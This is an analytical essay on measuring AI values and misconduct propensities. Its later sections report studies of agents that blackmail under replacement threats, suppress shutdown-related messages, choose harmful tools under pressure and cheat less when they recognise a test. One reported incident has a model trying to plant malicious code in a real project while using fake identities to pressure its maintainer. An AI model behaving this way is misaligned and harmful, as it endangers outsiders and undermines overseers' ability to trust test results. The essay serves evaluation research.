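Here μ is the average utility of an outcome and σ is how much that utility fluctuates from one choice to the next. The function Φ is an S-shaped curve that gives 0.5 when the two averages are equal and approaches 1 as A's average rises further above B's. The formula fits well only if the model's choices are consistent with each other. If a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of utilities could reproduce its choices.

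*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mazeika and colleagues found the fit was good, improved in larger models, and remained good after translation, rephrasing, new option labels and unrelated text at the start of the prompt. They concluded that models develop coherent value systems with stable rankings and exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another.

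In all of those checks, the model's task stayed the same, which was to answer a bare question. Trhlik and colleagues put the same kind of question inside a work task.

### Five writing tasks

The researchers told each model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and that it had to choose between two options to complete the task. One line before the question named the task, and another after the options told the model to reason within that task. The model could write a few hundred words of reasoning before it chose. A fifth, neutral version contained only the question. They reversed the option order in half of the runs and collected over 1.2 million choices from five models.

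Their first experiment revisited an earlier audit, which had concluded that GPT-4o-mini favoured rich Western places and had treated this preference as built into the model. The models compared 15 countries on four matters of taste, such as which has "better vibes" or cooler people, and on two matters of fact, democracy and life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers tested whether each pair of writing tasks produced different choices. The choices differed, by the usual statistical standard, in 37% of the 300 comparisons, including 40% of those on matters of taste and 31% of those on matters of fact.

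The researchers ran two controls on one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, to find out whether rewording would have had as much effect. Changing the writing task had produced significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons (again 37%). Paraphrasing produced them in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature (the sampling randomness) produced them in 8 of 150, or 5%, the rate expected by chance at this significance threshold. The contrast is convincing for this model and this kind of question, but a count of significant differences doesn't measure how large they were.

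The size of the effect is clearer from the North-South gap, the average distance between the rankings of richer and poorer countries. On matters of taste, the gap changed by 1.9 places out of 15 across writing tasks, compared with 0.4 on matters of fact. Compared with their own averages, all five models leaned further towards the Global South when writing a video script and further towards the Global North when answering the bare question. The earlier audit had used bare questions, so it probably measured its model near the Global North end of its range. Three of the five models leaned towards the Global South overall on matters of taste.

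### What survives of the utilities

In their second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues repeated the work of Mazeika and colleagues on a smaller scale. They used 50 outcomes in six groups: human lives, money, animals, world events, the power of AI systems, and the model's own survival or replacement. They fitted a separate set of utilities for each writing task.

The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed between writing tasks. Rankings from two tasks correlated at 0.96 on average, because models put saving lives above receiving money, and money above debt, whatever they were writing. The order within each of these groups was less stable. An outcome's rank differed significantly between two tasks in about 22% of comparisons, and 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. The typical change was small, at 2.5 places out of 50. Outcomes involving world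 events, such as nuclear war, moved least, and those involving animals moved most.

The exchange rates changed more. To calculate them, the researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. Suppose that in a school essay, preventing a death has a utility of 3 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 2, so preventing the death counts for 1.5 times as much as the money. If the utilities in a Reddit post are 3 and 0.8, it counts for 3.75 times as much, and the exchange rate has changed by a factor of 2.5. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided the highest rate among the five writing tasks by the lowest. The median ratio, averaged over the models, was 2.47.

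| Model | Country comparisons that changed (of 60) | Outcome ranks that changed | Median shift in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 12.0% | 1.69-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 17.4% | 2.15-fold |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 29.4% | 2.33-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 17.6% | 2.49-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 33.0% | 3.68-fold |

The 2.47-fold figure compares the two most extreme of five tasks. For two tasks picked at random, the typical shift was 1.55-fold. Noise alone would make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest, so the natural baseline would be the same calculation for five repeats of a single task. Ratios also become unstable when the outcome in the denominator has a utility near zero. This probably explains much of the extreme end of the results, where one pair in ten shifted by more than about 22-fold. When the researchers measured value against a large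 sum of money instead, the value of a human life still varied nearly twofold.

These ratios also don't establish the exchange rates that people find alarming. A ratio of utilities gives a number of lives only if two lives are worth exactly twice as much as one, and the choices don't show that.

Even so, some of the changes are hard to explain by arithmetic alone. For six of seven world regions, preventing AI self-modification ranked above preventing one death there when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay. The same was true for two regions when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other three versions. These included the bare question, so testing with that alone would have missed the effect.

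The utilities still capture a model's broad priorities, as originally claimed, and nothing in the new results suggests that the choices within a single writing task are inconsistent with each other. But the results contradict the claim that a model has one fixed set of exchange rates. Testers also can't treat answers to the bare question as the model's true opinion and the other tasks as distortions. On average, the rankings from the Reddit post differed most from the others, followed by those from the bare question.

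Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, changed the most, whereas in the gambling experiments newer and larger models were steadier. Real shifts are easier to detect in a steadier model, which may explain part of the pattern in the first two columns. It can't explain the exchange rates, which don't depend on a significance test. A more capable model may simply be better at writing what each kind of reader expects.

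A model asked to write a Reddit post might choose what a typical Reddit user would choose, as a novelist gives a character opinions that the novelist doesn't share. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user wants. They point out that the choices vary in either case. Knowing this is enough to predict what the model will write, but not to determine what it values.

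They also had nine models write 2,500 free texts each and scored the texts for emotion and personality. The models' rankings on these scores had an agreement of 0.66 across the five tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, which implies an average correlation of about 0.58 between pairs of tasks. That correlation, which psychologists use to measure consistency, is far above Newcomb's 0.14. But each score averages hundreds of texts, and averaging raises such correlations, as Epstein pointed out. The differences between the models were also tiny.

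### Stories that should make no difference

A writing task can give a model a reason to answer differently, but Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for changes that give it no such reason. They took their idea from experiments in which trivial circumstances seemed to affect human kindness. People were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls in one experiment and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower in another. Philosophers called situationists think such results undermine the idea of character.

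The researchers collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They removed anything that could reasonably excuse bad behaviour, such as a death in the family. They then placed a story before a moral question, usually joined by the word "Later", and measured how the probability of each answer changed. In most tests, they calculated these probabilities directly from the models' outputs, so random variation between runs could not inflate the results.

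In dilemmas without a clear answer, adding a story changed the probability of choosing an action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, up or down. In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories reduced the probability of the right action by as much as 30 points, with the largest drop in the small model Llama 3.2 3B.

About 20 points of that last 30-point drop came from putting any story at all in front of the question, rather than from an unpleasant mood. Compared with a neutral story, unpleasant ones lowered the probability of the right action by at most 9 points.

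The emotional tone of the stories mattered more when the models judged other people's conduct. Gemma 3 4B was 48 percentage points more likely to call an everyday action wrong after an unpleasant story than with no story, and 53 points more likely than after a neutral one. The stories also changed the verdicts on longer dilemmas from a Reddit forum, but the direction varied across models.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably reduce the effect, and in some models it made the effect larger. Letting Qwen3 4B reason before answering also made little difference. Its reasoning in one case suggests that the effect occurs because the model treats a question about what to do as a question about what usually happens. After a story about an untidy roommate, the reasoning included the possibility that the user might be in a bad mood and what such a person would be likely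 to do.

The percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Three of the four models in the main experiments had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, consistently showed smaller effects and is now far less capable than leading models. The design is still useful because it includes a control that was missing from the hostage dilemmas, where Sauter and Schirmer added only context that might plausibly matter.

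### Personality scores at work and after a divorce

In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a personality questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks (ready-made scaffolding) to see whether the scores changed with the situation. The questionnaire scores each of five traits out of 60: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and distress). The models answered it under neutral conditions, then again after the prompt had placed them in one of six locations, such as a bar or a workplace, or told them they had been through one of six life events, such as getting married or losing a job.

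Under neutral conditions, the personality scores hardly varied over five trials, but they changed with the situation, sometimes a great deal. After a "divorce", GPT-4o-mini scored about 10 points lower on extraversion and nearly 12 points higher on neuroticism. The AutoGen framework also used GPT-4o-mini, but its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations, where the model on its own typically lost about 2. The software around a model can evidently affect its scores more than the location in the story does.

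The reported sizes of these changes are only a rough guide. The paper's text reports a rise of over 14 points in Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism after a divorce, while a table of average changes lists 0.071 for the same model and event. Rises and falls may partly cancel out in that average, but the two figures are hard to reconcile.

Even exact figures would be hard to interpret. A model told that it has just been divorced may answer as a divorced person, who could well report more distress. The change in score may show only that the model followed the prompt, so it is weak evidence that a model working on a budget would become less conscientious because the accounts belonged to a divorce lawyer.

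Researchers also disagree about whether the neutral baseline is steady. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models' scores varied significantly more than people's when both took the same tests repeatedly, and that rewording the questions changed the models' answers. The two studies used different procedures, so both could be right, but a steady baseline shouldn't be assumed.

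### Does variation disprove stable values?

One possible interpretation of these results is that models have no stable values. The argument is that a value should guide choices wherever it applies, so a model with a fixed value for human life would apply the same one in a school essay and a video script. The value differs between the two, so on this view the model has only responses that particular prompts bring out. Trhlik and colleagues come close to this position when they describe preferences as context-dependent measurements rather than fixed properties of a model.

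An exchange rate from a school essay doesn't describe what the model will choose in a video script, so a developer who reports one without the other is overstating the result. Something about the model may still be stable, though. If a value is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, it can produce different choices in different situations, and the whole pattern of choices across all the writing tasks may be stable.

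Mischel makes the same argument about people. Two people may be equally aggressive on average, even though one bullies subordinates and is charming to superiors while the other does the opposite. If each keeps to this pattern year after year, the variation is evidence about what they want.

This reply is compatible with any result. If a fixed relation between prompts and choices is enough to count as a disposition, no experiment could show that a model lacks one. A model whose parameters don't change always assigns the same probabilities to the same text, so every model has such a relation, even one whose choices depend on the number of letters in the prompt.

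A model's choices count as a pattern only if a description based on a few features of the situation fits them and also predicts choices in situations other than those used to find the pattern. "More favourable to the Global South in video scripts" might count, unlike a list of 10,000 prompts with the model's answer to each.

### Telling a pattern from noise

The summer camp method can test for such a pattern in a model, but the second set of scenarios has to be new. Observers at the camp never saw the same teasing twice, so their second set of encounters was a fresh sample. A tester can give a model exactly the same prompts again, and its profile will then be almost unchanged even if accidents of wording produced it.

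Suppose a tester picks four kinds of situation in which an assistant finds an overlooked error, and writes two separate sets of scenarios for each, with different companies, documents and mistakes. These are invented disclosure rates for two assistants:

| Situation | C, first set | C, second set | D, first set | D, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor will read the report | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
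| The manager has announced the savings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Routine report | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Nobody is likely to check | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

C and D look alike in the first set. Both average 0.65 and seem to give way when the manager has boasted. In the second set, C shows nearly the same pattern again, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two columns. D still averages 0.65, but its correlation is zero, so its low rate after the announcement must have come from something in the particular scenarios rather than the kind of situation.

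Four situations are too few to support a conclusion about one real model, because a high correlation could easily arise by chance. Mischel and Shoda used only five situations, but they averaged over many children. A tester could use more kinds of situation or average over many models.

The tester also has to decide whether to subtract the models' average behaviour in each situation, as the camp study did for children. Subtracting it shows whether a model has a pattern of its own. Otherwise, the test can also pick up patterns that all models share, such as the lean towards the Global South in video scripts. That lean appeared in all five models, so it is unlikely to be noise, but it doesn't distinguish one model from another.

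By this standard, the existing evidence is encouraging but incomplete. In the country experiment, paraphrasing had little effect on Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that its profile would stay similar under new wording. But each writing task was represented by a fixed pair of lines, and a stronger test would use many different news articles and Reddit posts. The irrelevant stories come closer to meeting the standard, since the researchers used ten unpleasant ones and got similar results with ten unpleasant pictures. Judgments of everyday situations tended to be harsher after an unpleasant story, but the effect had no consistent direction in the longer Reddit dilemmas, so the pattern may apply only narrowly.

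A tester can then look for the feature of the situation that changed the model's choice. A video script differs from a school essay in tone, audience and use of the first person, and the experiment changed all three together. If the audience matters, a model might also choose differently in a private letter, and if the first person matters, it might do so in a diary. A tester could separate these features by using a formal video script or a first-person school essay. Researchers at the earlier camps had the same problem, because they recorded where the children were, such as in a dining hall or a woodworking session, without knowing what about the place affected them.

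A model's behaviour can follow a consistent pattern and still be bad. For example, a model that reliably judges strangers more harshly after reading about a bad smell has a genuine disposition by the standard above, but no sensible norm would justify it.

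## Changing the conditions under which an agent acts

Like the writing tasks, scenarios in which an AI agent misbehaves usually combine several conditions that could each explain its choice. Suppose a tester builds one on the overlooked invoice. In the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, the operator tells the assistant to protect the client's confidence in the project. An email in the assistant's inbox says that the company will replace it if its budget figures turn out to be wrong. The assistant gives the new total without mentioning the earlier error.

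There are at least three explanations for this silence. The assistant may have acted to avoid replacement, which researchers call self-preservation. It may have obeyed the instruction about the client's confidence. Or it may be so easy to manipulate that a determined tester could get almost any behaviour out of it, with or without a threat. The tester has to change the scenario to tell these explanations apart. If the assistant discloses the error after the tester removes the email, but removing the instruction makes no difference, self-preservation becomes more likely. The opposite result would make obedience more likely. If the assistant's choice changes just as much when the tester adds irrelevant emails, such as ones about the office car park, it is probably easy to manipulate.

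The explanations also lead to different predictions. An assistant that followed a badly written instruction may behave well under a better one, while an assistant that protects itself could cause trouble in any situation where it might be replaced.

In several well-known experiments, models blackmailed people when threatened with replacement, interfered with their own shutdown or hid their abilities, without being told to. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues criticised this research as anecdotal and said it lacked clear hypotheses and proper controls. A control here is a scenario that is identical except for the suspected cause. For example, blackmail by a model that faces replacement is evidence of self-preservation only if the model blackmails less when nobody plans to replace it. The criticism applies less to the blackmail experiments, which included some comparisons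 of this kind. It also influenced *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment that varied twelve conditions independently.

### Twelve conditions, varied independently

The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, studied what they call unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions a model takes on its own that the people responsible would disapprove of. They built 11 test environments from six basic scenarios, each with an opportunity for such behaviour. In one, the agent picks out important messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the agent. In another, it filters spam and can throw away a security alert about an AI system copying itself out of the company's control. In a third, a user asks it to send an urgent email opposing a hardware purchase, and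 it can fail to do so.

They then chose twelve factors to vary:

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the system prompt gives the agent a goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour |
| Whether that goal conflicts with the goals of the people around it | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| Whether the agent faces replacement or a milder threat | Instructions on how to reason about the task |
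| Whether people will review its actions | The amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything | The date on which the scenario takes place |
| Whether people can supposedly read its reasoning | The label on the section for its reasoning |

The division comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that intelligent agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue some of the same strategies, such as staying in operation. A factor is strategic if the thesis implies that it should affect how useful the unsanctioned behaviour is to the agent. For example, an agent that suppresses a message to stay in operation should do so less often if the chief executive will hear the news anyway. The researchers describe the division as a judgement call. For instance, a goal in the system prompt counts as strategic, but it is also an instruction,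 so an agent that responds to it may just be obeying it.

For every run, software picked a value for each factor at random, independently of the others. Runs with and without a threat therefore had, on average, the same mix of dates, instructions and other factors, so the researchers could attribute a difference in behaviour between the two groups to the threat. Each run also contributed to the comparison for every factor in its environment. The researchers left a few factors out of environments where they did not fit.

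The researchers collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and published their main questions and methods in advance. An AI judge decided whether each run contained the behaviour they had described for that environment.

### From odds to rates

To estimate the effect of each factor, the researchers used logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))))

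b is the starting level for a given model and environment, F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the twelve factors in that run, and each c is the amount that its factor's value adds. These amounts add up inside the exponential, so their effects on the odds multiply.

Suppose the assistant stays silent about the invoice in 20% of runs, so the odds of silence are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A threat of replacement with an odds ratio of 2 would double the odds to 0.5, a rate of 0.5/1.5, or 33%. If the instruction to protect the client's confidence has an odds ratio of 3, the threat and the instruction together raise the odds to 0.25 × 2 × 3 = 1.5, and the rate to 60%.

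An odds ratio of about 2 also describes a rise from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10% or from 96% to 98%. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer this scale to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%, even though both are rises of four points. But a company that wants to know how often its assistant will stay silent still needs the rate. The threat and the instruction that raise silence from 20% to 60% would, at the same odds ratio, raise it from 1% to only about 6%.

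The formula assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the other factors. A threat that mattered only when nobody would review the agent's work would break this assumption, and the regression would average it into a weaker effect across all runs. The researchers tested a few such combinations, found nothing significant and did not look further.

### When testers tune a scenario until it fails

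In the first versions of the environments, the models typically showed no misconduct, so there was nothing to compare. The researchers rewrote the scenarios until some appeared, which took around a dozen attempts for some environments. This practice is common in the field, but it is risky when the aim is to find the cause of the misconduct. It can lead to circular analysis, in which testers select a scenario because it produces a result and then treat that result as evidence about why it happened.

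Suppose a threat of replacement has no effect on the assistant. One draft in ten, with or without a threat, contains a quirk of wording that makes the assistant stay silent in 40% of runs, and the other drafts never produce silence. A tester interested in threats rewrites the threatening scenario until a draft produces silence, then deletes the threat to make a control. If the deletion changes the text enough to make it a new draft, the control has a one in ten chance of containing such a quirk, so its expected rate of silence is 4%. The tester compares 40% with 4% and wrongly concludes that the assistant is trying to preserve itself.

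More runs would correct for a setting that looked bad by chance, but they won't correct this, because the accident is in the text and every run uses the same text.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested each rewrite on random combinations of the twelve factors and aimed for changes that raised the average rate of misconduct across those combinations. This avoided favouring scenarios with a threat over scenarios without one. They also picked the models for these trials at random, to avoid tuning the scenarios to a single model's weaknesses.

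The precautions did not remove the problem entirely. The researchers sampled some conditions more often because they expected more misconduct there. For example, the system prompt included a goal in 89% of runs, and 75% of runs had a conflict of goals. The researchers therefore tested the rewrites mostly under those conditions, which would tend to exaggerate the effects of both factors. They acknowledge this bias but don't think it is major.

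### Which conditions mattered

Four factors had the largest effects: a goal in the system prompt, a conflict between that goal and other people's goals, instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about acting independently. In cases where either goal factor clearly affected a model in an environment, it increased misconduct 92% of the time. Threats, and claims about who could read the agent's reasoning, had the expected effect less consistently. Human review and the chance of success were even less consistent.

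Threats tended to increase misconduct, which gives some support to the self-preservation explanation. But the agents responded more reliably to their goals and instructions. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything made little difference, which suggests that the agents were not calculating its consequences closely. The researchers point out that this comparison isn't entirely fair. Conflicts and threats often took up several paragraphs of a scenario, while the clues about whether an action would work were usually subtler, so the agents may have missed them.

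The researchers compared the strategic factors with the non-strategic ones by measuring how much each group improved the regression's predictions. Because the two groups overlap in what they can explain, the researchers averaged the improvement from adding the strategic factors first and the improvement from adding them after the others. They then divided this average by the improvement from all twelve factors. For example, suppose all twelve improved the fit by 100 units, the strategic factors alone by 60 and the non-strategic ones alone by 50. Adding the strategic factors last would improve the fit by 100 − 50 = 50 units, so the strategic share would be the average of 60 and 50 divided by 100, or 55%.

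The actual share was slightly over half, and for most models it fell between 30% and 70%. It did not clearly rise or fall as models became more capable. The share covers only what the regression explains, so it does not show that half of all unsanctioned behaviour is strategic. In a check on a few models and environments, the twelve factors often explained much less than a regression that also included environment-specific details. Even that larger regression explained, on average, only about half of what was predictable.

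The result also depends on which behaviours count as misconduct. In the email scenario, recent Claude models often asked the user to confirm the request before sending anything, and the judge counted this as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent. A cautious human assistant might also ask for confirmation. In another environment, agents had to review records of other AI systems for cheating, and many approved the systems because they had not read all the records. That looks more like a lack of ability than a propensity for misconduct.

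With all environments included, the clearest trend was that more capable models were more sensitive to conflicting goals. When the researchers left out the four most debatable environments, the effects of the two goal factors shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models, and so did the share explained by strategic factors. Much of the trend came from the email scenario, so it is weak evidence that more capable models are becoming more strategic.

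Some models also produced very little misconduct to analyse. GPT-5 produced it in only one of the 11 environments and Claude Opus 4.5 in two. The researchers left six models out of their model-by-model comparison of strategic shares because the data were inconclusive.

Surface details generally had less effect in the experiment. Rephrasing the user's instructions made practically no difference, and changing the label on the reasoning section made very little. But adding irrelevant material increased misconduct in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's, while Google's hardly changed. A tester who adds a threatening email should therefore compare the result with that of a scenario containing an equally long but harmless email.

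Järviniemi and colleagues are cautious about generalising their results. They tuned the environments to produce misconduct, some models noticed that they were being tested, and many of the behaviours were fairly mild. They also lacked a detailed account of how each agent understood its situation or what outcome it was pursuing, so they can say that a strategic factor changed the behaviour but not that the agent was following a strategy.

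### Pressure and harmless-sounding names

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, focused on changing the pressure on the agent and the names of its tools. They combined 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, which gave 5,874 test cases. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological security, chemical security and self-proliferation, in which an AI system copies or spreads itself without human oversight.

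To separate propensity from ability, the researchers gave the agent simulated tools that do the difficult work for it. In each case, the agent can use a safe tool or a harmful one. In the instructions, the researchers tell the agent that both tools achieve the same result, warn it not to use the harmful one and describe the damage that tool would do. When the agent uses the safe tool correctly, it gets an error message reporting a fault in the software behind the tool. The pressure on the agent takes one of six forms: a deadline, a financial incentive, a shortage of resources, a chance to gain power, a threat to its survival or cues about evaluation.

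The paper looks closely at four models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. All four chose the harmful tool significantly more often under high pressure than under none. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it most often, in 79.0% of cases under pressure.

Because of the error messages, an agent that insists on the safe tool makes no progress, so it often has to choose between failing at its task and causing harm. This figure therefore measures how readily an agent gives up on a task at least as much as how willing it is to do damage when a safe method works. The result is still useful, because people and machines have the most reason to break rules when the permitted method fails.

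The researchers also gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names. In one case, the original name referred to forcing a privilege escalation to read some logs, and the new one described a mode for direct access to them. The tool's function and the warnings about its consequences stayed the same. With such names, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, an odds ratio of nearly 8.

Pressure and renaming test different things. A deadline gives the agent more incentive to use the harmful tool. Under the safety norm, the deadline doesn't justify using the tool, but the tester can measure how much pressure it takes before the agent uses it anyway.

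Renaming a tool doesn't change what the agent gains from using it or the damage that follows, so the name is much closer to a surface detail. An agent that avoids a tool only when its name sounds dangerous is responding to the label rather than the consequences, which Sehwag and colleagues call shallow alignment. An ordinary name might suggest that the operators consider the tool routine, but that hardly justifies a shift of more than 43 percentage points when the prompt explicitly describes the damage.

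This seems to conflict with the finding that rephrasing instructions made almost no difference. One possible explanation is that the rephrasings left all the signs of danger in place, while the new names removed the most obvious one. The models and tasks also differed. The practical lesson for companies that use agents is to test them with the names their tools will have in actual use, since real software rarely labels its dangerous functions as harmful.

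### Replaying a real failure

In July 2026, UK AISI had a real case of misconduct to investigate. It was testing models' hacking skills by asking them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations outside the test. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. The attempt failed, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

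Several conditions could have contributed. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' usual filters against hacking. They had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to exceed its limits to solve the task, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Mythos 5 had also described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise.

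UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces a follow-up study, which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in full in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, with some details altered. In long runs, software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary so that the model can keep going. They edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They then either let the agent continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI system imitating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

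With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it continued the task instead, it went on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. The investigators then added a section to the summary telling the agent not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

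The replays separate two possible causes of the attack that could not be told apart from the original incident alone. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was real, more evidence should have stopped it. It still attacked when given more evidence, although its answers changed. An explicit prohibition did change its actions in most runs. The 16 edits also help check whether the prohibition itself had an effect. Investigators chose the run to replay because it went wrong, so almost any change might be expected to reduce the misconduct. These edits changed much of the text without reducing the misconduct, so the later drop probably came from what the prohibition said.

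Models other than Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often continued the attack under conditions in which they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models. Even so, a tester who relied on questions would have badly misjudged what most of these agents would do.

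The investigators also looked at how the models justified themselves, and listed 15 arguments they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such assistants too. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic. All of the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The investigators suggest this is "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that would let it finish its task.

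The suggestion is plausible, but the one-sidedness of the arguments is weaker evidence than it seems. The maintainer was a real person, so the evidence favoured that conclusion and it needed fewer bad arguments to support it. A better test would include cases where the target is simulated, and cases where calling it simulated would make the task harder to finish. The case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger if the errors always favoured whichever answer let the agent continue.

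To find out whether the incident was an isolated one, Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 new simulated hacking challenges. These are the shares of runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
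| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Similar scores can have different causes. When Opus 5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly wrote that attacking would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's score of zero may reflect a lack of ability or opportunity, and it could attack more often if attacking became easier. This explanation needs further tests because a model's written reasoning may not show why it acted as it did.

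The 32% for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have acted differently on the real internet. The newer Claude models scored low, but they often suspected that the challenge was an alignment test and may have behaved better as a result.

The replays show that Mythos 5's behaviour was not a one-off accident and that more evidence about the maintainer would probably not have prevented it. They can't show what Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was during the original run, and the incident report describes the evidence on this as mixed. They also don't show what in the model's training caused the behaviour, or how often it would occur outside hacking challenges.

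It is also unclear how much the difficulty of the task contributed. UK AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push agents towards breaking rules, which would fit the results from *PropensityBench*. But all 100 new challenges began with a record of failed attempts. To test this, the investigators would have to give agents the same challenges without that record, or with an easy permitted solution, and see whether the agents still attacked outsiders.

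## From test results to behaviour in real use

A company that is thinking of using the assistant for its reports needs to know what it will do about real errors, but the company has only test results to go on. Suppose the assistant disclosed its error in all 1,000 of the testers' scenarios, each with a different company, document and reader. To conclude that it will nearly always disclose in real use, the company has to accept three premises:

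1. The assistant does not treat tests differently from real work.
2. The tested settings represent the ones in which people will use it.
3. The testers sampled enough settings to catch the failures that matter.

Psychologists use the term "predictive validity" for how well a test score forecasts behaviour outside the test. The assistant could have achieved its perfect score even if all three premises were false, so the score doesn't establish predictive validity.

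### A feature that every test shares

The testers varied the companies, currencies and documents, but all 1,000 scenarios were tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. If the assistant recognises tests and behaves better in them, its choice depends on a feature the testers never varied.

Suppose the assistant always discloses when it recognises a test and discloses 40% of the time otherwise. If it recognises all 1,000 scenarios as tests, it gets the same perfect score as an assistant that always discloses. Another thousand scenarios of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two, because both would pass again.

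Scenarios that the assistant mistakes for real work are far more informative. If it failed to recognise ten of the tests, the chance that it would disclose in all ten is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. A perfect score is therefore strong evidence if the testers know that the assistant mistook at least a few scenarios for real work, but this is difficult to know.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models deliberately trained to behave differently in evaluations and in deployment. The models used type hints more often when a coding task looked like an evaluation than when it looked like real use. Type hints are optional labels in Python code that show whether a value is, for example, a number or a piece of text, and using them is harmless and easy to count. A tester who gave such a model a thousand evaluation-like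 tasks might find that it used type hints very consistently and still be wrong about the code it would write for real users.

The researchers then resampled the models' written reasoning to remove every mention of testing they could detect. The main model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in evaluation-like tasks, and a smaller model used them 65 points more often.

These models show that such a gap is possible and can persist with no visible sign in the reasoning. They don't show how common it is in models that nobody trained to have one. Some early evidence on this comes from a leading commercial model. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving two Anthropic models a task with a built-in opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying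 that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

### What the test seems to be for

If models always behaved better when they recognised a test, testers could treat their results as a best case. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes safety scores as optimistic upper bounds.

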